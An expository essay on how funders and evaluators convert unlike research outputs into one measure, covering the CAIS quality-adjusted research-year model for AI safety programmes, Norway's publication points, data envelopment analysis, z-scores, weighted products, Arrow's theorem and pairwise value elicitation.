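The definition of relevance matters most here. The modellers define it as "the rate at which we would trade off an hour of labor" on a topic against an hour of otherwise similar labour on adversarial robustness. Relevance is therefore an exchange rate between topics, like *r*. They define the weights for types of researcher and for ability in the same way, with a research scientist and a researcher of average ability as the reference points. Saying that an hour on trojans produces ten times as many QARYs as an hour on adversarial robustness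 only restates a judgement that CAIS made beforehand.

The number of QARYs that one participant in a programme produces over a career is

*Q* = *s* · *a* · ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*,

where *s* is the weight for the type of researcher, *a* is ability, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research, *v* is relevance, *p* is productivity, *d* is the discount for timing, and *k* is the probability of still working in AI after *t* years. The benefit of a programme is the total over its participants minus the total without the programme.

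The modellers begin with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant without it. With no discounting, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6, or 58 per $1 million. If the students went into trojans research instead, the same calculation would give 580 per $1 million for the same hours of work.

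Applied to real programmes and two invented baselines, the models gave the following results.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: five years of a PhD student on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
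| Baseline: one year of a scientist on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

One reader was puzzled that a year of a scientist's work could count as 84 years. The calculation multiplies the year by 10 for work on trojans and by another 10 for the scientist's ability, which gives 100. Adjustments for timing and productivity reduce this to 84.

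The weights also explain much of the gap between the programmes. Before the modellers adjusted for types of researcher, the workshop produced 1.7 times as many QARYs per dollar as the prize. The adjustment raised this to 9.4 times, because many of the prize's entrants were engineers, who count for a tenth of a scientist, while the workshop attracted more professors, who count for ten scientists. The topic mattered too. The modellers estimated that a hypothetical prize on power aversion, much like the Trojan Detection Challenge but with $15,000 less in awards, would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million instead of 390.

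The figure for the social needs the most caution. A reader calculated from the code that the modellers had credited the event with about half a QARY per attendee, which seemed surprisingly high for a social. They had counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. They had estimated the effect on people's choice of topic by asking practitioners and then adjusting the answers for consistency. They conceded that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important quantity, and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. The rate also can't be extended very far, because spending $1 million at $5,200 an event would take about 190 socials, and the modellers expected socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

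Changing the student models' assumptions about labour costs, fixed costs and job prospects barely moved the results on a logarithmic scale. But two plausible views of a topic's relevance could change a programme's benefit by three orders of magnitude, since a 10% chance of moving someone to a topic with relevance 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them to a topic with relevance 1,000.

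### The price of waiting

The discount for timing is an exchange rate between the same research done in different years. In the models, research is worth 20% less with each year of delay, so a research year eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of one today. One research year today therefore equals about 6 in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD.

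The modellers discounted later research because new fields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so one more researcher matters more in a field of 3 than in a field of 300. They thought that if mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) had begun a year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers, and they considered even a 30% discount plausible. They acknowledged that others expect the best safety research to need more advanced models and concepts than existed at the time. Someone who valued next year's research 20% *more* than today's would trade one research year today for as little as 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. That person would value a student's work eight years from now about 26 times as much as someone who applied a 20% discount.

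The ranking of the programmes depends on the discount rate. A higher rate favours programmes for professionals over those for students, and at very low rates the undergraduate stipends rank first overall. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones, because it includes PhD students who will produce research soon. The order of the three professional programmes never changes, since they all affect research straight away.

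The discount can also settle the comparison between A and B. If programme A's 30 research years all lay eight years in the future, they would count as about 5 of today's. A's total would then be 5 + 2*r* and B's would still be 10 + 12*r*, so B would be worth more even if policy reports were worthless.

The discount is easy to overlook when converting another measure into QARYs. In an online discussion of AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces people to safety research, one commenter started from an estimate of $30,000 per new researcher. He assumed that each would do 10 years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research and arrived at 333 QARYs per $1 million, about the same as for the undergraduate stipends.

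Another commenter replied that this was much too optimistic. At a 20% discount rate, even a researcher who produced one QARY per year forever would produce only 5 discounted QARYs, and the models would also count a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The first commenter then recalculated, assuming that a ten-year career produced 4.5 discounted QARYs, that half of the participants became scientists, and that the rest counted for nothing. This gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million, and he noted that a three-year delay before participants started work would halve it again. The estimate fell from more than twice the student group's figure to about half of it, with no change in the cost per researcher.

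### When policy work counts for nothing

QARYs measure only research, so they give no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The modellers describe this as the unit's most important limitation. Under a unit like this, programme B's policy reports would count only for any research years that went into them. With *r* = 0, the scores are 30 for A, 10 for B and 24 for C, so C beats B. A funder who used QARYs to choose between these programmes would be taking a strong position on policy work, perhaps without noticing.

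The modellers suggest two remedies. One is to model what QARYs lead to, such as highly cited papers or a change in existential risk, and compare different kinds of programme by those later effects. The other is to fix an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, which would at least prevent inconsistent priorities, such as a funder valuing a report at three research years in one grant round and at half a research year in the next. But the fixed rate could still be wrong, and they do not propose a rate.

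The modellers acknowledged that the weights reflect CAIS's own views and that most began as guesses made after "a short moment of thought". They wanted the results to support decisions without determining them, and hoped that people who disagreed would publish their own models. A critic who thinks a professor is worth 3 scientists rather than 10 can change one number and see how the results differ. This is probably the best argument for such a unit, since a committee's general impression can't be tested that way.

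### Official points for publications

Governments have used units of this kind to distribute money. In 2006, Norway began allocating about 2% of its funding for universities and colleges according to the number of publication points each had earned. Sivertsen (2018), in *The Norwegian Model in Norway*, describes the aim as a single weighted indicator that would cover peer-reviewed work in every field and make it comparable across departments and institutions.

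The indicator divides journals and publishers into two levels. Level 2 is for the most prestigious, which publish about a fifth of the work in each field. The University of Oslo gives these weights:

| Publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Monograph | 5 | 8 |

A monograph is therefore worth five articles at level 1 but 2.7 at level 2. *Calculation of points for academic publications*, from the country's former research information system, Cristin, describes the weights as "academically determined", meaning that they rest on judgement.

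In the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework of 2021, by contrast, panels of academics graded individual publications, and a university could ask for a long book to count as two outputs. The framework gave 60% of the total weight to outputs, 25% to impact outside academia and 15% to the research environment. A department with 16 staff submitted 40 outputs and 2 case studies of impact, so each output carried 1.5% of the weight and each case study 12.5%. The rules thus made one case study worth about eight outputs, although they did not state this rate.

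Norway's reporting system gives most policy reports no points. *Reporting instructions (NVI)*, issued by Sikt, the agency that now runs the system, requires a publication to present new insight in a verifiable form, be accessible to most interested researchers, and appear through a channel with peer review. Work reports, textbooks and popular science books normally earn no points. According to the instructions, this definition is meant to direct money towards the activity it is supposed to support, not to settle what science is. Twelve policy reports could therefore earn no points even if they were very valuable to a ministry.

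Some Norwegian researchers objected to these zeros. Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, found that many wanted a third level, either a higher one to reward the very best journals or a lower one to give credit for textbooks and reports. The evaluators advised against adding levels because many researchers already considered the process of assigning journals to levels opaque and open to special interests.

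They also found that the points favoured some fields over others. A professor in the humanities earned about two and a half times as many points, on average, as a professor in the medical sciences. The main reason seemed to be that co-authors split the credit, so if an ordinary article had four authors, each received a quarter of a point. According to slides from Cristin, balance between fields mattered because the indicator helped to fund universities with different mixes of subjects.

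Norway changed the rule for publications from 2015 onwards, so that an institution's points now depend on the square root of its share of the authors, multiplied by 1.3 if there are co-authors abroad. An institution with one of an article's four authors gets √(1/4) = 0.5 points instead of 0.25. This helps fields where large teams write papers together, but it also makes an article's total value depend on where its authors work. An article by four authors at four Norwegian universities gets 2 points in total, while an identical article by four authors at the same university gets 1.

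The evaluators had suggested another option, splitting the budget into a separate pool for each broad field, as Denmark did. A historian's book would then no longer compete with a surgeon's article.

### How researchers responded

The evaluation by Aagaard and his colleagues is also the best evidence here on what happens when a government pays for points. It combined publication data with interviews and two surveys, one of them sent to nearly 10,000 researchers, of whom 34% responded. From 2004 to 2012 the total number of publication points rose by 82%. The number of researchers who published almost tripled, while research staff grew by about 21% from 2005 to 2012. The growth seems to have come largely from people and institutions that had published little before.

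It is harder to tell how much of this the points caused. Funding for Norwegian research rose sharply in the same period, and publication in internationally indexed journals was already increasing before the indicator began. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that the indicator had probably contributed, since output grew faster than resources. They had no comparable group of Norwegian universities without the indicator, so their conclusion remains a judgement.

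There was little sign of the damage critics had feared. The evaluators found no evidence of "salami publishing", in which researchers split one study into several papers, and the citation impact of Norwegian research stayed about the same. Researchers produced more of the work that earned points, but their work did not get noticeably better, and the evaluators doubted that the system had ever been designed to improve quality.

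The growth continued even though the money attached to each point fell considerably, possibly because the points had taken on other uses. Universities monitored individual researchers' points, set targets for them and compared departments, although the designers had warned that points were unsuitable for judging individuals. The evaluators thought the system's simplicity, though rightly praised, had made this hard to prevent. They also worried that it could harm working conditions and job satisfaction in ways publication data would not reveal.

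Norway has since stopped using points to fund universities. Torras (2024), in *Utredning av publiseringsindikatoren*, traces the change to a government white paper of 2022–2023, which signalled the end of results-based research funding for the sector. Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) announced that the points would no longer affect university budgets from 2025 but would still count towards funding for research institutes and the health sector.

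Officials continue to maintain the system because those sectors still depend on the points. At its meeting on 12 September 2025, the national publication committee discussed better data for deciding which journals belong in level 2, possibly for use from 2026 (Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget, *Referat fra møte 12. september 2025*, 2025). The database it had been using covered 95.5% of the journals in rheumatology but only 16.4% of those in Nordic studies. The committee kept the limit for level 2 at 20% for the time being, and a possible increase to 25% would first require advice on how it would affect funding for institutes and hospitals.

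Universities still count their points. The University of Bergen (2026) reported 3,282 publications for 2025, worth 3,104 points. According to the university's minutes from April 2026, publication per researcher in 2025 was stable at Bergen and rose at the universities of Oslo, Trondheim and Tromsø. Researchers had probably begun much of that work before the funding changed, so it is too early to tell whether they will publish less now that the points bring their universities no money.

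## Rankings that use no exchange rate

An evaluator can try to rank programmes from the counts alone, without guessing *r* or using a unit that already contains someone else's guess. Several established methods do this, but some leave A and B unranked, and the others rely on a value of *r* that nobody chose.

### Dominance

Programme A has more research years and more reports than C, so A is better at every positive *r*, by 6 + *r* research years. A would still be better if reports did harm, as long as each one did less damage than six research years do good. The ranking also holds if value isn't additive, for example if the second report is worth far less than the first, provided that more of either output is an improvement when the other stays the same.

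The ranking still depends on the value judgement that both outputs are good and that nothing missing from the table counts against A. This judgement is mild, but it can fail, as it did for the hiring round that Sempere valued negatively. A badly researched policy report might also do harm.

Because it assumes so little, dominance ranks only one of the three pairs. B beats C only if *r* is above 14/11, or about 1.27, and the order of A and B depends on whether *r* is above 2. Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of quantities grows. If the counts are unrelated, the chance that one of two programmes leads on every quantity is 1 in 2 with two quantities, 1 in 16 with five, and 1 in 1,024 with the eleven dimensions that Jaffe proposed. Real counts are usually related, since large organisations tend to produce more of everything, and this makes dominance more likely. But large organisations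 also cost more, so they may not dominate smaller ones when cost is included in the comparison.

### Data envelopment analysis

Suppose a fourth applicant, E, offers 18 research years and 6 reports for $1 million. Neither A nor B dominates E, but a funder that split the money equally between work like A's and work like B's would get 20 research years and 7 reports, which is better than E on both counts. If programmes can be scaled down like this, the funder has no reason to choose E. E beats A only when *r* is above 3 and beats B only when *r* is below 1.33, so it never ranks first.

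Data envelopment analysis (DEA) finds such cases systematically. It judges each programme by the weights that flatter it most. For programme *i*, the analyst looks for the non-negative weights *a* and *b* that maximise

(*aR*ᵢ + *bP*ᵢ) / max (*aR* + *bP*),

where the maximum in the denominator is the best score that any programme achieves with the same weights. A programme that can reach 100% is on the frontier. Applied to the four programmes, the method gives these scores:

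| Programme | Research years | Policy reports | Most flattering *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | Anything up to 2 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 12 | 2 or more | 100% |
| C | 24 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| E | 18 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

C and E can't blame their scores on biased weights, since no other weights would have given them a higher score. But the method lets an applicant treat the other output as worthless, as C does to get its 80%. A programme with 31 research years and no reports would also be on the frontier, even if the funder cared a good deal about policy. Every extra column gives applicants another chance to lead on something. Analysts can forbid extreme weights, but they then have to state bounds on *r*.

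*Assessment of academic departments efficiency using data envelopment analysis* applies DEA to the departments of a single university. It uses both standard versions of the method, one of which assumes that outputs grow in proportion to inputs, while the other allows returns to vary with size. Promotions contributed most to the departments' "super-efficiency" scores, followed by public service activities, and this result is presented as guidance on what inefficient departments should concentrate on. According to the paper, the method is deterministic, so it makes no allowance for error in the counts.

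The finding about promotions concerns which output the flattering weights relied on. The calculation produces those weights, so the result doesn't imply that anyone at the university thought a promotion was worth more than a public lecture.

Super-efficiency is an attempt to rank the programmes on the frontier. The analyst leaves a programme out of the comparison when calculating its own score, so the score can exceed 100%. Among A, B and C, B ranks first with 600%, because it has six times as many reports as A and the weights that maximise its score ignore research years. A scores only 129%, because C has nearly as many research years.

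The order of A and B changes if C is replaced by a programme D, which costs the same and has no research years and 5 reports. B dominates D, just as A dominates C, so neither C nor D could ever win the money. But A's score rises to 300%, because no remaining rival has more than 10 research years, and B's falls to 260%, because of D's 5 reports, so A now comes first. The method uses no single *r*, since it scores A and B with different weights, and their order depends on which dominated programme also applied.

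### Standardised scores

A more familiar way to combine unlike quantities is to standardise them. A programme's z-score on a quantity is its distance above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Z-scores have no units, so adding them can seem reasonable.

Across A, B and C, research years have a mean of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 8.38. Reports have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.97.

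| Programme | z-score, research years | z-score, reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.03 | −0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | −1.35 | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.32 | −0.81 | −0.49 |

A wins. To find the exchange rate, write *σ* for a standard deviation and multiply each programme's sum by *σ*ᴿ, the one for research years. This leaves the order unchanged, and apart from a constant that is the same for every programme, the total becomes

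*R* + (*σ*ᴿ/*σ*ᴾ) *P*.

Adding z-scores is therefore the same as setting *r* to the ratio of the standard deviations, here 8.38/4.97, or about 1.69. This is below the break-even rate of 2, so A must rank higher.

If D replaces C, the standard deviation of research years rises to 12.47, because D has none, and that of reports falls to 4.19. The implied *r* is now about 2.98, and B wins with a score of 1.09, against 0.30 for A and −1.39 for D, although there is no new evidence about the value of a report. With all four programmes in the group, *r* is 2.73 and B still wins. With only A and B, *r* is exactly 2 and they tie, as any two programmes must if each leads on one quantity.

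An evaluator could put two columns on the same scale by equalising their standard deviations, their ranges or some other measure of spread, and each choice implies its own exchange rate.

| What the evaluator equalises | *r* with C in the group | Winner | *r* with D in the group | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.69 | A | 2.98 | B |
| Range | 1.82 | A | 3.00 | B |
| Average distance from the median | 1.82 | A | 3.00 | B |
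| Highest value minus the mean | 1.24 | A | 2.94 | B |
| Mean minus the lowest value | 2.83 | B | 3.08 | B |

Citation analysts do something similar when they compare papers from different fields. They commonly divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. If the average is 5 in mathematics and 20 in cell biology, one citation in mathematics counts as much as four in cell biology. This correction is sensible if the averages differ only because biologists write longer reference lists. But it also treats the average paper in each field as equally valuable, so the scores can't show that one field is doing more useful work than another. For A, B and C, dividing each column by its mean sets *r* to about 4.3 and ranks B first, whereas the z-scores rank A first.

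### The case for equal variance

The best argument for standardising comes from moral philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider someone who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory scores the available options in its own units, and nothing fixes how many units of one equal a unit of another. They propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, which gives the same results as using z-scores. They add, more speculatively, that the method might help a government weigh development programmes that improve wellbeing but damage the environment, even if the two values are incommensurable.

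Their aim is to give each theory "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions when the theories are equally credible. One way to make this precise is to treat each column as a point in three-dimensional space, so that the research years for A, B and C become (30, 10, 24). A column with three equal entries could not affect the ranking, so a column's influence can be measured by its distance from the line of such points. The distance is 14.5 for research years and 8.6 for reports. Dividing research years by 1.69, the ratio of the standard deviations, makes the distances equal.

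This result depends on using ordinary Euclidean distance. Another measure of distance would lead to equal ranges, and a third to equal average distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues prefer variance partly because a second argument supports it. They imagine adding a tiny amount of credence to one theory and ask how much the resulting decisions improve by that theory's own standards. Under certain assumptions, the improvement is the same for every theory only if the variances are equal.

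They also give a good reason not to equalise ranges. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, telling a lie is as bad on the first as causing all that agony is on the second. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, despite being almost certain that she should lie to save her family. A similar problem arises in a grant round when one applicant has far more reports than anyone else.

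The philosophers recognise that the result can depend on the options the decision-maker faces. They distinguish narrow methods, which standardise within one decision, from broad methods, which standardise across all the decisions one might face, and they prefer broad methods. A funder could follow this approach by calculating standard deviations from every application of the past ten years. Swapping C for D would then make almost no difference. The philosophers accept that broad methods are much harder to use, because one has to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options.

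A broad method would make *r* stable but not necessarily correct. If policy institutes began to vary more in how many reports they publish, the standard deviation would rise and each report would count for less, even if officials found the reports as useful as before. Equal influence is also easier to defend for moral theories than for columns of a table. Someone who finds two theories equally credible has a reason not to let one decide everything, but a funder has no such reason to give reports as much influence as research years unless it has already judged that they matter about equally. Even for theories, the three philosophers mention the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly.

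*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by a collaborator on the project, is more pessimistic about the search for a principled method and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

### Multiplying instead of adding

Z-scores avoid units by measuring each programme against the other applicants. An evaluator could instead require a formula that uses only a programme's own counts and gives the same ranking whatever their units, so that switching from reports to pages, or from research years to research hours, never changes the order. Economists who work on environmental indices have a similar requirement. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an index meaningful if the order it produces does not depend on the units of its variables. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, warn that many indicators in use can lead to contradictory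 judgements about the state of the environment. Their *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004) approaches the choice of an index through social choice theory.

The requirement leaves very few formulas. If all the quantities are positive and the ranking is continuous and increasing in each, it must be the ranking given by a weighted product,

*R*^α × *P*^β,

with positive exponents α and β. *Determining merged relative scores* contains a general version of this theorem. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied many related conditions for combining numerical judgements and often found that only the geometric mean, which is a product with equal exponents, satisfied them.

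Suppose two programmes tie, and the second has twice as many research years as the first and a third as many reports. If the units change so that every count of research years doubles and every count of reports falls to a third, the first programme has the numbers that the second had before, and the second has four times the first's original research years and a ninth of its original reports. A change of units can't break the tie, so programmes with these two sets of numbers must tie as well. Repeating the step gives a series of tied programmes that lie on a straight line when the logarithms of their counts are plotted. Other changes of unit shift the line without tilting it, so all the ties lie on parallel lines, and a ranking with this property is a weighted product.

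With equal exponents, A scores 30 × 2 = 60, B scores 10 × 12 = 120 and C scores 24. Counting pages instead of reports, at 50 pages per report, changes the scores to 3,000, 6,000 and 1,200 but keeps the order the same. The exponents, however, take the place of the exchange rate *r*. With an exponent of 2 on research years and 1 on reports, A scores 1,800 and B scores 1,200, so A ranks above B. The two tie when the exponent on research years is about 1.63 times the exponent on reports. Equal exponents mean that a small percentage gain in research years makes up for the same percentage loss of reports, and someone has to judge whether it does.

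The exponents also imply an exchange rate of (β/α) × (*R*/*P*) research years per report, which differs between programmes because *R*/*P* does. With equal exponents, one more report is worth 15 research years to A, which has only two reports, but 0.83 research years to B. A varying rate might suit a funder who thinks that research and policy work need each other, but it contradicts the assumption of additive units.

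A weighted sum also gives the same ranking after a change of units, as long as the evaluator converts *r* along with the counts. The theorem applies to formulas that stay fixed while the units change, so it gives no reason to prefer a product to a sum if the evaluator is willing to state a rate.

Zeros cause the most trouble in practice. D scores 0 × 5 = 0, and so would a programme with a thousand research years and no reports, which would rank below C. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied people's utilities, but the same mathematics applies here. They showed that if zeros are possible, no continuous ranking that stays the same when each output's unit is changed independently can also satisfy the strong Pareto principle, which requires a programme to rank higher whenever it has more of one output and no less of any other. The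 product breaks this principle because 1,000 research years with no reports ties with 10 research years with no reports.

Evaluators sometimes avoid zeros by adding 1 to every count, but this makes the ranking depend on the units again. If reports are counted, C scores 25 × 2 = 50 and a programme with 60 research years and no reports scores 61 × 1 = 61. If pages are counted instead, C scores 25 × 51 = 1,275 and the other programme still scores 61.

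If values can be negative, even the weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when one programme scores higher than another on every quantity, allows only rankings in which a single quantity decides everything. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result. An evaluator who thinks that some projects do net harm therefore can't rank them by multiplying their quantities together.

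### Treating each quantity as a voter

The last method uses even less information, only the order of the programmes on each quantity. The programmes rank A, C, B by research years and B, A, C by reports. An evaluator can treat each ranking as a ballot and combine the two with a voting rule.

One rule gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. A gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1. If D replaces C, the ballots become (A, B, D) and (B, D, A). B then gets 3 points, A gets 2 and D gets 1, so the winner changes, as it did with z-scores.

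A majority vote between each pair avoids this problem, since C's position can't affect the contest between A and B. But with two quantities that contest is a tie, and with three or more the majorities can form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use such a cycle to show that every narrow method of standardising can give inconsistent rankings. Suppose three quantities have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks three programmes Z, Y, X, the second X, Z, Y, and the third Y, X, Z. When a group has only two programmes, standardising preserves only which one leads on each quantity, so it amounts to a weighted vote. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by the same margin, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

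In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that combines individual rankings into one overall ranking can avoid all such problems. His theorem imposes four conditions on the rule, which for research programmes would be as follows.

- The rule works for any combination of rankings by the separate quantities.
- If one programme leads another on every quantity, it ranks higher overall.
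- The overall order of two programmes depends only on how the quantities rank those two.
- No single quantity settles the order whenever two programmes differ on it.

With three or more programmes, no rule satisfies all four conditions. The points rule breaks the third. Ranking by research years and using reports only to break ties breaks the fourth. It would put a programme with 30.1 research years and no reports above A.

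Amartya Sen extended the theorem by considering rules that use more than rankings. Okasha (2011) explains in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that knowing the size of the gaps on each quantity doesn't help unless the evaluator can also compare a gap on one quantity with a gap on another, such as 20 research years with 10 reports. An exchange rate makes this possible. Once the evaluator allows that comparison, a weighted sum with any positive *r* satisfies all four conditions.

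The one exception is when every quantity has a natural zero and can't be negative. Percentage changes are then comparable without a common unit, and the weighted product is the rule that uses them to satisfy Arrow's conditions. Research years and counts of reports both qualify. A committee's score from 0 to 5 for policy influence would not, because a score of 4 need not mean twice as much influence as a score of 2.

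### The same theorem applied to scientific theories

Okasha was writing about how scientists choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no neutral algorithm exists for weighing these criteria against each other. Kuhn thought many ways of weighing them were acceptable, but Okasha pointed out that if each criterion only ranks the theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining the rankings is acceptable.

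Okasha suggested the same escape as Sen, which is to use richer information. Bayesians, for example, rank theories by multiplying the probability of the theory before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The rules of probability give these two numbers equal exponents, but no comparable rule fixes the exponents for research years and reports. Okasha also acknowledged that richer information leads back to Kuhn's position, with many acceptable algorithms and no way to pick one. A funder is in much the same position, since *r* = 1 and *r* = 3 satisfy Arrow's conditions equally well.

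Stegenga (2015), in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objected that scientists rarely have the richer information. Counting a statistical model's free parameters measures its simplicity, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. He also argued that criteria must share a scale to be comparable. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agreed that the information is often missing but rejected the second claim, citing the result about percentages. Okasha seems right about this, though comparing percentages still does not determine the exponents.

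Michael Morreau also objected that the first of Arrow's conditions is too strong for theories. If one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule need not handle the opposite ranking. In the same paper, Okasha conceded the point but replied that the impossibility can hold even with fewer possible rankings, and that nobody had shown whether it does in this case. The economist John Weymark partly answered that question for two criteria without ties, where the ranking on one is fixed in this way. A rule can then satisfy the other conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion always decides at least one pair.

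Morreau's objection doesn't help a funder much. Programme A might easily have produced 12 reports and B only 2, so a rule for grant rounds has to work for any ranking.

More recent work tries to avoid this problem by using grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories on every criterion with the same set of verbal grades, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) continues the discussion in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Grant committees already do something similar when they mark applications as excellent, good or poor under several headings.

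Shared grades make different quantities comparable, but the exchange rate depends on where the committee draws the grade boundaries. Suppose it grades both 30 research years and 12 reports as excellent, and both 10 research years and 2 reports as poor. A and B then tie, with one excellent and one poor grade each. The committee has treated a gain of 20 research years as equal to a gain of 10 reports, so it has set *r* to 2 over this interval. If a member thinks 12 reports are only good, the committee can settle the disagreement only by discussing how many reports are as valuable as 30 research years.

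## Asking people for relative values

A committee that needs an exchange rate can ask its members how many research years a policy report is worth. It can also ask how many times as valuable programme B is as programme A, and calculate the rate from the answer. If a member answers that B is twice as valuable, then 10 + 12*r* = 2 × (30 + 2*r*), so *r* = 6.25 research years per report.

Some answers don't fit any exchange rate between reports and research years. B has six times as many reports as A and a third as many research years, so under the additive formula it can't be more than six times as valuable, however much a report is worth. A member who says B is ten times as valuable must either reject the formula or have paid little attention to the counts.

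### From ratios to values

Pairwise elicitation extends this kind of question to a whole collection of items, in four steps.

1. Choose the items, and the pairs to ask about.
2. For each pair, ask how many times as valuable one item is as the other.
3. Choose a reference item and give it the value 1.
4. Combine the answers into a value for every item.

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) used an app that chooses which pairs users compare by merge sort, a procedure that sorts small groups and then merges them. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, but merge sort needs at most 45 of them. It also stops users from saying that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, though they can still contradict themselves about how much better one item is than another.

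Sempere illustrates the last step with three routes from one item, say an essay, to the reference item, say a paper. Someone says the essay is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times the paper, which makes the essay worth 60 papers. The same person says the essay is worth 5 times N and N is worth 4 times the paper, which makes it worth 20 papers. Asked to compare the essay and the paper directly, they say 25. Sempere takes the geometric mean, (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), which is about 31.

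The ordinary mean would be 35, but the result depends on the direction of the comparison. If the same person had made the comparison in reverse, the answers would have been 1/60, 1/20 and 1/25, with a mean of about 1/28, not 1/35. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it gives 31 essays in one direction and 1/31 in the other.

A commenter, Ryan Carey, suggested fitting all the answers at once by least squares on a logarithmic scale, and Jonas Moss later wrote a post on the statistics of such experiments. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the answer to how many times as valuable item *i* is as item *j*, the model is

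log *m*ᵢⱼ = *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *v* is the logarithm of an item's value, *e* is the error in the answer, and the reference item has *v* = 0. The regression picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

For the essay, the result is about 28 instead of 31. If every answer is equally noisy, a chain of three answers has three times the error variance of a single answer, so it gets a third of the weight. Sempere's method gives all three routes the same weight.

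In the regression, answers are inconsistent when no set of values can fit them all. Going from the essay to the paper by the long chain and back by the direct answer gives 60/25 = 2.4, instead of the 1 that consistent answers would give. At least one of the four answers in this loop must therefore be wrong, but the loop doesn't show which. The regression spreads the discrepancy evenly over the four, which is reasonable only if they were all equally prone to error.

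### Two tests on researchers

In March 2022 Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he respected to compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the comparisons. The reference item was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which he thought was very good but still attainable. He hoped that the combined answers would give him a unit of research value, and that forecasters could then predict how the group would rate new projects.

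The researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders, with a few exceptions. Linch Zhang, for example, rated one of his own posts much more highly than the others did. They disagreed much more about the ratios between the documents' values. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his top-ranked document at about 130,000 times his bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

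When a reader doubted that such large gaps were plausible, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry. He reckoned that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these ratios assumes that value is proportional to each factor. If making 1,000 times as many new points made a book only 100 times as useful, the gap would shrink by one order of magnitude.

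A wide range also gives a person more influence, because Leech's large gaps outweigh Moorhouse's small ones in a geometric mean. One reader suggested z-scores to give everyone equal weight. Sempere preferred the share of the total value that each researcher assigned to each document.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued one document at 2 times a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at 2 times a fourth. The first should therefore have been worth 400 times the fourth, but when he compared them directly in the app, he said 33. The geometric mean of the results from these two routes is 115, while the regression gives 62 if it uses only these four answers. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but even his answers put one ratio at 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

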